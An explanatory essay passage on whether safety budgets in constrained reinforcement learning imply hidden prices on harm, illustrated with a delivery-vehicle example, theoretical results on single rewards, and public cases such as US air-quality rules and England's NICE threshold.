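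A budget at a corner of the curve fits a range of exchange rates. Likewise, a weight equal to the slope of a straight segment fits a range of harm levels. With mixing, for example, a weight of 40 is compatible with anything from 3 to 8 collisions a month.

The price implied by a budget and the collision level implied by a weight don't depend only on the person who sets the budget or weight. When the better route planner from the earlier example raises fast driving to 2,000 deliveries, the price implied by a budget of 4 rises from 40 to 120 deliveries per collision, and the level implied by a weight of 100 rises from 3 to 8 collisions. The company hasn't changed its safety requirement in either case. Whether it has nevertheless judged what a collision is worth is a separate question.

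Paternain and colleagues describe weights and limits as equivalent because they "trace the same Pareto front", or trade-off curve. They add that the relation between the two is not simple and that limits are often considerably easier to specify. Someone who knows the curve can calculate either number from the other, but the equivalence doesn't establish which one a person is better able to choose.

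### When the right weight leaves the policy open

Even a designer who knows the correct weight may not get the correct policy from it. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls the belief that the correct weight is enough the "scalarization fallacy". (To scalarize is to combine several objectives into one number.) In the simplest example, an agent has one state and two actions. The first action loses 1 unit of reward and the second loses nothing, but the agent must take the first at least half the time. If $x$ is the probability of the first action, the best policy is therefore $x = ½$.

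With a multiplier, the agent instead minimises

$$x + \lambda\left(\tfrac12 - x\right) = (1-\lambda)\,x + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

For $\lambda$ below 1, the best choice is $x = 0$, which breaks the requirement. For $\lambda$ above 1, it is $x = 1$, which loses twice as much reward as necessary. The correct multiplier is 1, because each extra unit of required probability reduces the reward by one unit. But then the expression equals ½ for every $x$, so the agent has no reason to prefer the right answer, $x = ½$, to $x = 0$ or $x = 1$.

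The delivery vehicle has the same problem at a budget of 4, where medium and fast driving tie. A weight sets how much reward the agent loses per collision but doesn't limit the number of collisions, so the designer still needs the budget to choose among the tied policies.

Even the right weights can give little guidance on how to act. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrol robot that moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Choosing each move by a coin toss solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

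Suppose the robot now earns 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed number of points for each step in each region. If both regions are worth less than 1 point, the robot returns to base as often as it can and spends half its time there. If one region is worth more than 1 point and more than the other, the robot stays in that region forever. In the correct case, both regions are worth exactly 1 point. Every step then earns 1 point wherever the robot is, so every policy is optimal.

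Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the best constrained policies are always among the best policies under the correct weights. If only one policy is best under those weights, it must therefore be the best constrained policy. If several policies tie, the weights alone don't determine which one to use. Ties must occur whenever the best constrained policy has to randomise, because a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives another such case, in which the best policy chooses one action with probability 2/3.

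Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), however, note in *ReLOAD* that a fixed combined reward comes close to the right policy when the limit is near the highest or lowest value the agent can reach. The delivery vehicle fits this pattern, since it uses a single mode at budgets of 0 and 8. Altman's book also shows that in a problem with finitely many states and $n$ budgets, some best policy randomises in at most $n$ states. With one budget, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state and can act as predictably as an agent trained with a weight in all the others.

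These examples count against the view that budgets are just weights in another form, because the budget's shadow price isn't enough to reproduce the behaviour in any of them. They don't rebut the critics' main point, though, because each budget still has a shadow price.

### When no weight works

The cosine example from Ramirez and colleagues is a more serious failure, because there no weight makes the correct policy even tie for best. To find the price in that example, replace the limit of 0.5 on the harm, $\sin x$, with any limit $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The loss, $\cos x$, falls as the harm rises, so the best choice uses the whole limit:

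$$\sin x^* = \varepsilon, \qquad \cos x^* = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

Differentiating the loss with respect to the limit gives the price, which is the reduction in loss for each extra unit of harm allowed:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}}$$

At a limit of 0.5 the price is about 0.58. It rises as the limit loosens, to about 2.06 at a limit of 0.9, whereas the delivery vehicle's price falls as its budget grows. The trade-off curve bends the wrong way. If the designer uses the price at a limit of 0.5 as a penalty weight, the totals are:

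| $x$ | Loss | Harm | Loss + 0.58 × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| $\pi/6$ (the right answer) | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| $\pi/2$ | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.58 |

The program searches for the $x$ that gives the lowest penalised sum. The slope of that sum is zero at the correct $x$, as it should be at a solution, but the sum is higher there than at any other $x$.

This is consistent with the results above because the designer has to choose a single $x$. Choosing at random between $x = 0$ and $x = \pi/2$ would make the trade-off curve a straight line from a loss of 1 with no harm to a loss of 0 with a harm of 1. The exchange rate would then be 1 at every limit strictly between 0 and 1, rather than 0.58. So the exchange rate a budget implies depends on both the task and whether the designer can randomize.

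Ramirez and colleagues explain that, in general, fixed weights reach only the points of the curve that would touch a string pulled tight around it. If the loss and the harm are both convex, meaning that their graphs never rise above a straight line between two of their points, the correct weight recovers the constrained problem's solution. Deep learning rarely satisfies this condition. A designer also can't easily check whether the curve bends the wrong way near a particular limit, because tracing the curve there requires solving the constrained problem first.

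An exchange rate can still be measured in practice. In their classifier experiment with a 70% target, all 15 successful constrained runs finished with a multiplier between 1.83 and 1.86, although their step sizes differed by a factor of more than 40,000. At that rate, raising the target by one percentage point would add about 0.018 to the classifier's loss. The designers set the 70% target but not the exchange rate, which followed from the target, the data and the kind of classifier they used.

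Agents that can randomise avoid the cosine problem in theory, but most are neural networks, which can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that this limitation matters little if the network is flexible enough. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a small error, the gap between the constrained problem and the best weighted one is at most proportional to that error. They tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap grew as they made the agent's description of its position coarser, and with very coarse descriptions the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

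They also concede that most networks in use are less flexible than the theorem requires, because they output only an average action and sometimes a spread around it. A vehicle using such a network could aim for a speed between medium and fast but couldn't switch at random between the two in the same situation. If the in-between speed is worse than a mix, the trade-off curve may bend inward, in which case no weight will reproduce what a budget achieves. The company could recover the mixes by training two networks and using each for part of the month.

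## Whether choosing a budget means valuing the harm

If the delivery company limits its vehicle to 2 collisions a month, allowing a third would bring 200 more deliveries. Critics infer that the company values avoiding a collision at 200 deliveries, even if nobody there has ever said so. Their argument runs:

1. A binding budget has a shadow price.
2. The person who set the budget could have set a different one.
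3. Someone who gives up reward to avoid harm reveals what avoiding it is worth to them.
4. So anyone who sets a binding budget has chosen an exchange rate without stating it.

The mathematics in the previous section supports the claim about shadow prices, except in cases such as a budget of zero. It does not show what the person who chose the budget thinks, so the conclusion depends on the claims about choice and motive.

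### Limits that somebody else set

The person who enters a budget in the training code often didn't choose it, since it may come from a law or a client's contract. As Vamplew, Smith and colleagues point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), the engineers of a self-driving car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and they may not be responsible for how it is used. An engineer who enters a legal limit of 3 collisions a month reveals nothing about how much they value avoiding a collision. Critics can reply that their argument applies instead to the lawmakers who chose the number.

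A company's choice under a legal limit reveals less about how much it values avoiding collisions than a free choice would. Suppose the law allows 3 collisions a month and the company picks medium driving. If the company were free to choose, this would show that it values avoiding a collision at between 40 and 200 deliveries. Under the law, the company could have driven slowly but not fast, so its choice shows only that the value is at most 200 deliveries, and it could be zero.

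Some budgets are set for reasons that have little to do with how much harm is acceptable. Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 in all their constrained experiments so that they could compare algorithms. It would be a mistake to treat the resulting shadow price in each environment as their view of how bad it is for a robot to touch a vase.

### Limits set without seeing the price

Even a free choice reveals little if the person doesn't know what they are giving up. Two managers might both set a budget of 3 before anyone has trained the vehicle. One believes that fast driving would add 1,000 deliveries a month and rejects it anyway, which suggests that avoiding a collision is worth at least 200 deliveries to them. The other believes that fast driving would add almost nothing, because the vehicle spends most of its time at traffic lights. The true figure is 40 deliveries per collision, but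 neither manager chose the budget with that trade-off in mind.

The company's motive for choosing a budget may also have little to do with harm. If its insurer cancels the policy after a fourth collision, a budget of three collisions reflects what the insurance is worth to the company. People hit by the vehicle might put a very different value on avoiding a collision.

A budget that applies in many places makes the critics' inference even harder, since the exchange rate it implies may differ from place to place. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured this in simulated buildings. They used a competition in which one program has to control the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of buildings it has never seen. The program had to keep every zone within a comfortable temperature band at every five-minute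 step. This is stricter than the budgets discussed so far, which apply only on average.

An experiment compared two versions of a controller that predicts the effect of each possible setting and picks the cheapest. One version rules out any setting that it predicts will take a zone's temperature outside the allowed band, unless it finds no alternative. The other allows such settings but adds a penalty for each degree outside. In theory, the two behave identically once the penalty exceeds the shadow price of staying in the band. On 30 training scenarios, a penalty of 10,000 in the controller's internal units did 0.2% better than the strict limit. On 48 new buildings, the same penalty did 3.9% worse. The gap was 11.6% in Phoenix, 4.9% in Minneapolis, and zero in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. A penalty ten times as large matched the strict limit on both the training scenarios and the new buildings.

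The penalty of 10,000 failed in some of the new buildings because keeping them comfortable meant giving up more reward than in the training buildings. Someone who decides that offices should stay within a certain comfort band therefore accepts a different exchange rate between reward and discomfort in Phoenix than in Atlanta, probably without knowing either rate. It is hard to see how either one could be the value they place on comfort.

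But the same study also contains evidence for the critics' view. The competition combines comfort, energy and carbon into one score, with a weight of 0.6 on comfort. Chen and colleagues estimated the average shadow price of comfort in the training scenarios at about 0.15 on the same scale, roughly a quarter of its weight. When they rescored the same runs with lower weights on comfort, the strict limit did worse than a suitable penalty once the weight fell below about 0.15. At a weight of 0.006, the penalty version did 28% better. The strict limit was a good choice in the original competition because the organisers valued comfort so highly, and nobody could have shown it was a good choice without the organisers' exchange rate.

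Critics can therefore drop the claim about what the chooser thinks and claim only that whoever sets a binding budget determines how much reward the agent gives up to avoid harm, whether or not they know the amount. If the manager has seen the trade-off curve and is free to change the budget but keeps it at 3, it becomes much more reasonable to infer that they consider avoiding a collision worth between 40 and 200 deliveries.

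### Two cities with the same budget

The weaker claim is still a serious problem for anyone who sets budgets without looking at prices. Suppose the company expands to a second city, where heavy traffic means that driving faster brings few extra deliveries:

| Mode | Deliveries, first city | Deliveries, second city | Collisions in either city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Medium | 1,400 | 1,100 | 3 |
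| Fast | 1,600 | 1,150 | 8 |

The company sets a budget of 2 collisions a month in each city, which seems fair and consistent. In both cities the vehicle then drives slowly for half the month and at medium speed for the other half. Here is how that compares with some alternatives:

| Rule | First city | Second city | Total deliveries | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 2 in each city | 1,200 deliveries, 2 collisions | 1,050 deliveries, 2 collisions | 2,250 | 4 |
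| Budgets of 3 and 1 | 1,400 deliveries, 3 collisions | 1,000 deliveries, 1 collision | 2,400 | 4 |
| 100 deliveries per collision in both | 1,400 deliveries, 3 collisions | 1,000 deliveries, 1 collision | 2,400 | 4 |
| Budgets of 2.25 and 1 | 1,250 deliveries, 2.25 collisions | 1,000 deliveries, 1 collision | 2,250 | 3.25 |

With equal budgets, the company gives up 200 deliveries to avoid a third collision in the first city, but won't give up 50 to avoid a second collision in the other. Allowing one more collision in the first city and one fewer in the second would bring 150 more deliveries for the same total number of collisions. If the company used a single exchange rate between 50 and 200 deliveries per collision, it would make this change automatically.

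The last row is worse for the company, because it can't say that it accepts fewer deliveries for the sake of safety. It could make the same 2,250 deliveries with 0.75 fewer collisions a month, or 9 fewer a year, and those 9 happen only because nobody compared the two prices. The same objection applies to public safety rules whose implied prices differ.

Residents of the first city have a good answer, though. The total falls by 9 collisions a year because the second city has 12 fewer and the first has 3 more. With budgets of 3 and 1, people in the first city would live with three times as many collisions as people in the second. They may claim that their streets should be as safe as anyone else's, and that they shouldn't have to accept more injuries because a vehicle is more profitable there. This claim is especially strong if the extra deliveries mainly benefit the company, and weaker if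 the residents receive the 200 extra deliveries and would rather have them than the added safety.

So equal budgets can reflect a concern for who gets hurt, which a single exchange rate ignores. This defence works only if the company's reason is equal protection, and it raises the question of whether the budgets or each resident's risk should be equal. If the first city has three times as many people, budgets of 3 and 1 give every resident the same risk, while budgets of 2 and 2 give residents of the second city three times the risk of those in the first.

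The defence also depends on having a separate budget for each city. A single budget of 4 collisions for the whole company would produce the unequal split, because the vehicles make the most deliveries that way. A designer who uses exchange rates can also account for equality by adding a penalty for differences between groups, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did when they allocated rides to court. With equal budgets, the company makes 150 fewer deliveries a month than with budgets of 3 and 1. That may be the right choice, but the company has then traded deliveries for equality, and critics will want to know whether it did so on purpose.

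### Whether there is a point where more safety stops being useful

Ray and colleagues have a different reply, which would make equal budgets correct even without an appeal to fairness. They acknowledge that their case for separating harm from reward applies equally to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns about several rewards without necessarily having a limit on any of them. They prefer constraints because of what they call the natural "shape" of safety requirements. They say that below a certain level, which the budget marks, reducing the measured quantity further generally doesn't make the system meaningfully safer.

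If they are right, the loss from harm looks roughly like this:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } J_c(\pi) \le d \\ \text{very large} & \text{if } J_c(\pi) > d \end{cases}$$

Someone with this view has no single exchange rate for a budget to hide. Avoiding harm is worth nothing to them below the budget and an enormous amount above it, so they would keep the same budget whether its shadow price was 50 deliveries or 200. They should set a budget of 2 in each of the two cities and ignore the possible gain from moving a collision.

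Some quantities matter only when they leave an acceptable range. In the building competition, the comfort loss is zero anywhere inside the temperature band. Outside it, the loss grows in proportion to the distance from the band for the first 5 degrees and faster after that. An animal similarly has to keep its temperature, acidity and salt balance within survivable limits. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that such a need is a minimum condition to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise.

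Collisions are different because the second in a month can injure a pedestrian just as badly as the third. A company that reduces its average from 2 collisions a month to 1 prevents 12 a year. To defend a budget of 2 on the grounds of saturation, it would have to claim that preventing those 12 collisions would not make the vehicle usefully safer.

The examples that do saturate are mostly conditions that lead to harm, such as temperature or the distance between a car and a cyclist. Passing a cyclist at 3 metres may be no safer than passing at 2, because the chance of a collision is already close to zero at 2 metres. Harm itself, counted in injuries or deaths, rarely has a point below which further reductions stop mattering.

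If a 2-metre gap is enough, the designer can set the cost to zero at 2 metres or more and count only closer passes. This cost already accounts for saturation, so every unit of it is a pass that was too close. Saturation may be a good reason to define the cost this way, but it gives no reason to allow 25 close passes a month instead of 10. If anything, it suggests a budget of zero, which may be impossible to meet unless the car stays parked.

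Ray and colleagues give no evidence for saturation, and their method of scoring agents doesn't fit it well. When they measure safety during training, they count every unit of cost, including costs below the limit, because "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". They prefer the agent with the lower cost rate over training when two agents meet the limit and earn the same return. This is sensible, but it treats reductions below the limit as worth having.

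They may only mean that, below some level, further safety isn't worth the trouble. That is often true, and the word "usefully" allows this reading. But a designer who sets the budget for this reason has weighed the added safety against the trouble of achieving it, which is the comparison that critics say every budget involves.

### What a single reward cannot express

Critics who go further and say that a budget is just an exchange rate in another form are wrong, and the proof doesn't depend on saturation. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which goals an agent can pursue by maximising the expected sum of a single reward. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. It proves that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy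 five conditions. Four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences change when the same event is added to the start of each history.

Limits on expected cost can break one of the standard conditions, called independence. It requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C, since the chance of C is the same in both. Bowling and colleagues show this violation with a small abstract example, and it also occurs with the delivery vehicle.

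Suppose the budget is 4 collisions a month, and the company has to choose between medium and fast driving for next month. It is also waiting for a permit. Without one, the vehicle will stay parked all month.

| Plan | If the permit is certain | If the permit has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1,400 deliveries, 3 collisions | 700 deliveries, 1.5 collisions |
| Fast | 1,600 deliveries, 8 collisions | 800 deliveries, 4 collisions |

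If the permit is certain, fast driving breaks the budget, so the company chooses medium. If the permit has a 50% chance, both plans are within the budget on average, and the company chooses fast driving because it makes more deliveries. The chance that the vehicle won't drive at all leads the company to plan to drive faster. No penalty weight has this effect, because the chance of staying parked halves both plans' scores and leaves their order unchanged. With a weight of 100, medium driving beats fast driving by 1,100 to 800 when the permit is certain and by 550 to 400 when it has a 50% chance.

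The company's plan also fails when the permit arrives, because the company then expects 8 collisions and has to either slow down or exceed its budget. It could avoid this by applying the limit to each situation it might end up in, much as Gan and Mandal limit future cost after every history.

A limit on expected cost can also break continuity, which requires a break-even point between good and bad outcomes. With a budget of 3, the company prefers medium driving to slow driving, and slow to fast. There should then be some mix of medium and fast driving that it likes exactly as much as slow driving. But medium driving already uses the whole budget, so even a one-in-a-million chance of fast driving takes the average above 3, and the company would rather drive slowly. (The example of this in the paper contains a slip, because it treats an outcome that meets the limit as one that breaks it. Replacing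 that outcome with one that does break the limit repairs the example.)

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar result by comparing policies instead of lotteries. In their version of a constrained task, policies that meet the limit rank above those that break it. Policies that meet it rank by reward, and policies that break it rank by how close they come to meeting it. They prove that no single reward function produces this ranking, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

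The proof relies on a more general theorem: if any single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards, a weighted sum of those rewards can too. A designer who finds that no set of weights works therefore can't solve the problem with any other single reward.

The delivery vehicle shows why a budget can't pass this test. Under a budget of 3, slow driving ranks above fast driving because fast driving breaks the limit. But a vehicle that drives slowly for five sevenths of the month and fast for the rest averages exactly 3 collisions and makes about 1,170 deliveries, so this mix ranks above both. Under a single reward, a mix's score always falls between those of its two parts, so the mix can't rank above both.

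The earlier finding that a budget of 3 and a weight of 100 lead to the same driving applies only to the best policy. The two rank other policies differently. With a weight of 100, fast driving scores 800 and staying parked scores 0, while under the budget staying parked ranks above fast driving. Skalse and Abate think the whole ranking matters, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, and the reward has to guide the choice among imperfect ones. They accept that if a task means only a single desired policy, which depends on the current state and never randomises, some reward always makes that policy optimal.

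Methods that learn a reward from human judgements have the same limitation. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that many of them implicitly assume a single reward can express the task. If people judge behaviour by whether it stays within a limit, the learned reward can only approximate what they want.

These results weaken the hidden-rate argument. A person whose preferences match the ranking that Skalse and Abate describe has no exchange rate between reward and harm. They would give up no reward to reduce harm that is within the limit, but any amount of reward to reduce harm beyond it. The shadow price then describes the roads and the vehicle, not how that person values a collision.

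But probably few people have such preferences. Under a budget of 3 collisions, the ranking puts 1,001 deliveries with 2.9 collisions above 1,000 deliveries with none. It also puts one delivery with 3 collisions above 10,000 deliveries with 3.01. A manager who saw these pairs would probably reverse both, and would then be trading deliveries against collisions both below and above the limit. The theorems prove that a budget can express something that a single reward can't, but they don't show that anyone should want to express it.

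Hamidi and Deacon are more sympathetic to goals that break independence. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget", and they conclude that no single reward can represent such a goal. But the survivable limits that motivate the example don't quite support this conclusion. A lethal body temperature kills the animal whenever it occurs, even if the average over many lives is safe. A large penalty for dying captures much of this and satisfies independence. The reversals arise from limiting an average, which is common in constrained reinforcement learning but describes a lethal limit poorly.

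### Keeping harm and reward separate without a budget

Vamplew and colleagues also reject a single reward, but they don't conclude that designers should use budgets. They were responding to *Reward is Enough*, in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising one reward could account for all the abilities we call intelligence, and that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of goals. In a post for alignment researchers, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton had gone further after a talk in 2015, telling some of the same critics that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

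Part of their case is the mathematical point from the previous section, that some of the best compromises can't be reached with any set of fixed weights. They also make several practical arguments that would apply even if the right weights existed.

One reason to score deliveries and collisions separately is that priorities change. An agent that receives only a combined score can't tell how much of it came from each. If the company decides that collisions are twice as bad as it thought, the agent has to learn from the new score and will perform poorly until it has. An agent that has learned about deliveries and collisions separately can keep several policies ready and switch to another almost at once.

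Another reason to record reward and harm separately is that people need to find out what went wrong after an accident. An agent with a single reward can report little more than what it perceived and that its action had the highest expected score. With separate records, the company can find out how the agent weighed a faster delivery against a collision and what it would have done under a different trade-off.

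Vamplew and colleagues therefore propose a cycle of review and adjustment. The agent first learns a set of policies, each the best available under different priorities. It then carries out the one that fits the current priorities, and an overseer reviews the results. After a bad outcome, the overseer may only need to change the priorities, which doesn't require retraining. If the agent misjudged the consequences of its actions, it needs more training, and if the designers left out a kind of harm, they have to change the system itself.

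The proposal has drawbacks. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede that learning about several objectives usually takes more computation, especially as the number of objectives grows, and that researchers have spent much less time improving these methods than single-objective ones. Most of the evidence in the longer paper comes from biology and argument, and no experiment in it compares the cycle with a well-chosen penalty weight. In their own work on preventing side effects, however, the three researchers found that on some problems, tuning an agent to behave safely took much more time and effort with a single objective than with several.

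They also describe a practical difficulty with putting a limit into a single reward. Suppose the agent should maximise one quantity, provided that another is at or above a threshold when the episode ends. The second quantity may reach the threshold halfway through and later fall below it, so nobody can calculate the correct combined reward until the episode is over. The agent then receives zero at every step except the last, which gives it little information about which actions helped.

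All of this supports recording harm separately, as constrained reinforcement learning also does, but it doesn't support choosing a limit without looking at how much reward would be lost. Vamplew and colleagues want the people responsible for a system to receive a clear explanation of the available trade-offs and decide between them, which is close to what critics of budgets ask for. They also want the agent to detect when nobody has made the relevant decision. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. If the system can't reach a responsible person, it may shut down safely. If the parrot flies into the production line and there is no time for that, the system has to act at once and report what it did, so that people can decide afterwards whether it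 made the trade-off they would have wanted.

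## Public limits whose implied prices were measured

Governments have seldom compared the available trade-offs before choosing, unlike the overseers Vamplew and colleagues have in mind. For decades they have limited pollution, spending and accidents without saying what a unit of harm was worth, and economists have calculated the implied prices afterwards. These cases can show whether the limit was easier to agree on than the price, and whether anyone changed the limit once the price was known.

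### What a year of life costs in 587 programmes

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States. They divided the net cost of each by the years of life it saved, revising the published figures where they could to follow the same definitions. The results ranged from interventions that saved more money than they cost to those that cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

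| Type of intervention | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All | $42,000 |

The median medical intervention saves about 147 times as many years of life per dollar as the median toxin control. A later report by Tengs for NCPA, a US think tank, gives the example of phosphorus refining plants, where controlling radioactive emissions costs $2.8 million a year and saves at most one life a decade. The cost per year of life saved is $5.4 million.

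Tengs and Graham (1996), in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, estimated how many lives were lost because of this spread. They gathered yearly costs and effects for 185 interventions, on which the country was spending about $21 billion a year. They concluded that spending the same money where it did the most good would prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year, roughly double the number being prevented. This is the two-city problem from the previous section on a national scale, with hundreds of limits whose prices nobody had compared.

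The estimate has serious weaknesses. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, objected in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate Over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that many of the expensive environmental controls on the list had never taken effect. A government that rejects a measure costing $10 billion per year of life saved shows only that it values a year of life at less than $10 billion. The ratios also measure only survival, so a rule that mainly prevents illness or protects rivers looks like a very expensive way to save lives.

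The ratios are also averages over whole programmes, whereas a shadow price is the cost of the last step. A pollution limit might cost $50,000 per year of life on average but $1 million per year of life for its final tightening. Some of the numbers are also wrong. The NCPA report lists seat belts on 3% of school buses as costing $1.6 million a year and saving one child a year, but puts their cost at $2.8 million per year of life. If saving a child costs $1.6 million, each year the child goes on to live can't cost more than that.

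Even so, such errors would have to be enormous to close a 147-to-1 gap between medians. A better reason for caution about the 60,000 deaths is that no single official controlled the $21 billion. If a phosphorus plant stops filtering its emissions, for example, the savings go to its owners, not to a hospital.

It is hard to say that these limits were easier to agree on than a price, because nobody had tried to agree on a common price. Each limit came from its own statute and agency. Campaigners used the figures to argue that agencies should have to compare costs with benefits. In 1995 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required this comparison for major rules, but a similar bill failed in the Senate.

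### Air-quality limits that may not consider cost

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common air pollutants to a level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the agency tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. Trucking and manufacturing groups sued, arguing among other things that the EPA should have considered what compliance would cost.

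Some 40 economists, Kenneth Arrow among them, supported them on this point in a brief to the Supreme Court. The economists' case is strongest for pollutants with no known safe level:

1. Ozone and fine particles appear to harm somebody at any concentration above zero.
2. If only health counts, the limit should therefore be zero, or as close to it as nature allows.
3. Nobody proposes that, because it would close most of industry.
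4. So whoever picks a limit above zero has weighed something against health, and should do it openly.

*Clean Air*, in the magazine *Resources*, raised the objection by asking "how disproportionate a burden are we willing to bear" so that society can keep the belief it likes to hold, that clean air is priceless.

The Supreme Court ruled against the industry groups in February 2001, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act* notes that the decision was unanimous on the question of costs. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*, Justice Antonin Scalia (2001) relied on the text of the law. Because other parts of the Act explicitly require the EPA to consider costs and this part does not, he reasoned that Congress would not have hidden so important a power in a vague phrase. Congress, he wrote, does not hide "elephants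 in mouseholes". States can consider costs later, when they decide how to meet the limits.

This settles who may make the trade, but it doesn't refute the economists' third and fourth steps. A lower court had raised a version of them, objecting that the EPA had no criterion for stopping at 0.08 parts per million of ozone rather than somewhat lower, and that Congress had therefore handed over its power to make law. The Supreme Court replied that Congress need not specify in a statute "how much [of the regulated harm] is too much". Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed about costs, wrote separately that the Act doesn't require the EPA to eliminate all risk, and that the agency may consider the risks people ordinarily accept. That gives the EPA a reason to set a limit above zero, but deciding which risks are acceptable is the same kind of judgement on which Fischhoff's survey participants agreed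 so little.

Congress easily agreed on the principle. The House passed the 1970 Act by 374 votes to 1 and the Senate by 73 to 0, but the Act set no limits for ozone or particles. Litigation over the 1997 limits lasted almost four years.

The price was also public. Presidents require agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules, even when the law forbids them to use the result. In 1997 the EPA put the cost of fully meeting its ozone limit at about $9.6 billion a year, and the benefits it could express in money at $1.5 billion to $8.5 billion. These estimates had no legal effect, but they may matter more politically. In 2011 the EPA was about to tighten the ozone limit again, at an estimated cost of $19 billion to $90 billion a year, when President Obama asked it to withdraw the proposal and cited the burden on a recovering economy. Because the law barred the EPA from considering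 costs, they were weighed in the White House instead of in the agency's published reasons.

In 2014, a majority of the court also allowed the EPA to use a price when dividing the necessary cuts among upwind states. Some states can't meet the limits because pollution blows in from their neighbours, so the EPA told each upwind state to make the cuts available below a certain cost per ton. States where cuts were cheap therefore did more. This is a single exchange rate applied in several places, as in the two-city example. Scalia (2014) dissented, writing that the word "significantly" in the statute is not code for "feel free to consider compliance costs".

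### England's health budget and its official price for health

The government has set both a budget and a price for the English health service, and the two are inconsistent. The budget limits money and the aim is health, so the shadow price is the health that a little more money would buy. Economists usually state the inverse, which is the cost of one more quality-adjusted life-year (QALY). A QALY is a year of life in full health or a longer period in worse health.

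The official price is the one used by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the National Health Service (NHS) in England should routinely fund a new medicine. If NICE approves a medicine, the NHS has to fund it, normally within three months. NICE began work in 1999 without an explicit price. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in 2004, which reflected its committees' past decisions and was regarded as "a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access". Nobody had measured what the NHS gave up to pay for the medicines NICE had already approved.

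Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, measured the implied price of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Local health authorities spent different amounts on each of 23 areas of care, such as cancer or circulatory disease. They estimated how a change in an authority's total budget altered its spending in each area, and how that spending altered deaths from the diseases concerned. They then converted deaths into years of life, and those into QALYs, with further assumptions about quality of life.

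Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY. They put the probability that the true figure was below £20,000 at 89%, and below £30,000 at 97%, and they thought their estimate more likely too high than too low. The health department rounds it to £15,000. On that figure, a medicine that costs more than £15,000 per QALY takes more health from other patients than it gives to its own, so long as the budget is fixed:

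| Cost per QALY of the new medicine | QALYs lost elsewhere for each one gained |
|---|---|
| £20,000 (bottom of NICE's old range) | 1.3 |
| £25,000 (bottom of the new range) | 1.7 |
| £30,000 (top of the old range) | 2.0 |
| £35,000 (top of the new range) | 2.3 |

The new range, which dates from April 2026, moved the official price further from the measured one. No government had changed the standard range since NICE was founded. In December 2025 the UK agreed to pay more for medicines in return for tariff-free exports of medicines and medical devices to the United States, and ministers then took the power to set NICE's threshold. The department argued that the threshold reflects how much public money should go on medicines, and that elected ministers should weigh it against trade and investment as well as health. NICE expects the change to let it approve 3 to 5 more medicines a year, on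 top of about 70. A separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 applies to very rare diseases.

The department doesn't dispute the shadow price. It uses it routinely, as a small decision from June 2026 shows. Companies that sell branded medicines to the NHS pay back part of their revenue, and the government wanted to cut the repayment rate for newer medicines from about 25% to 16.5% for the companies outside its voluntary scheme. The Department of Health and Social Care's *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026) works through the consequences:

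1. The NHS loses about £7.5 million over three years.
2. At £15,000 per QALY, patients lose 503 QALYs.
3. Society values a QALY at £70,000, a figure derived from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, so the loss is worth about £35 million.
4. British shareholders of the companies gain about £2.2 million.

The minister signed it anyway, for the sake of benefits that the assessment doesn't put a value on, such as a stable system of medicine pricing and the agreement with the United States. The department's estimate of the health lost is public, so people can argue about whether those benefits are worth 503 QALYs.

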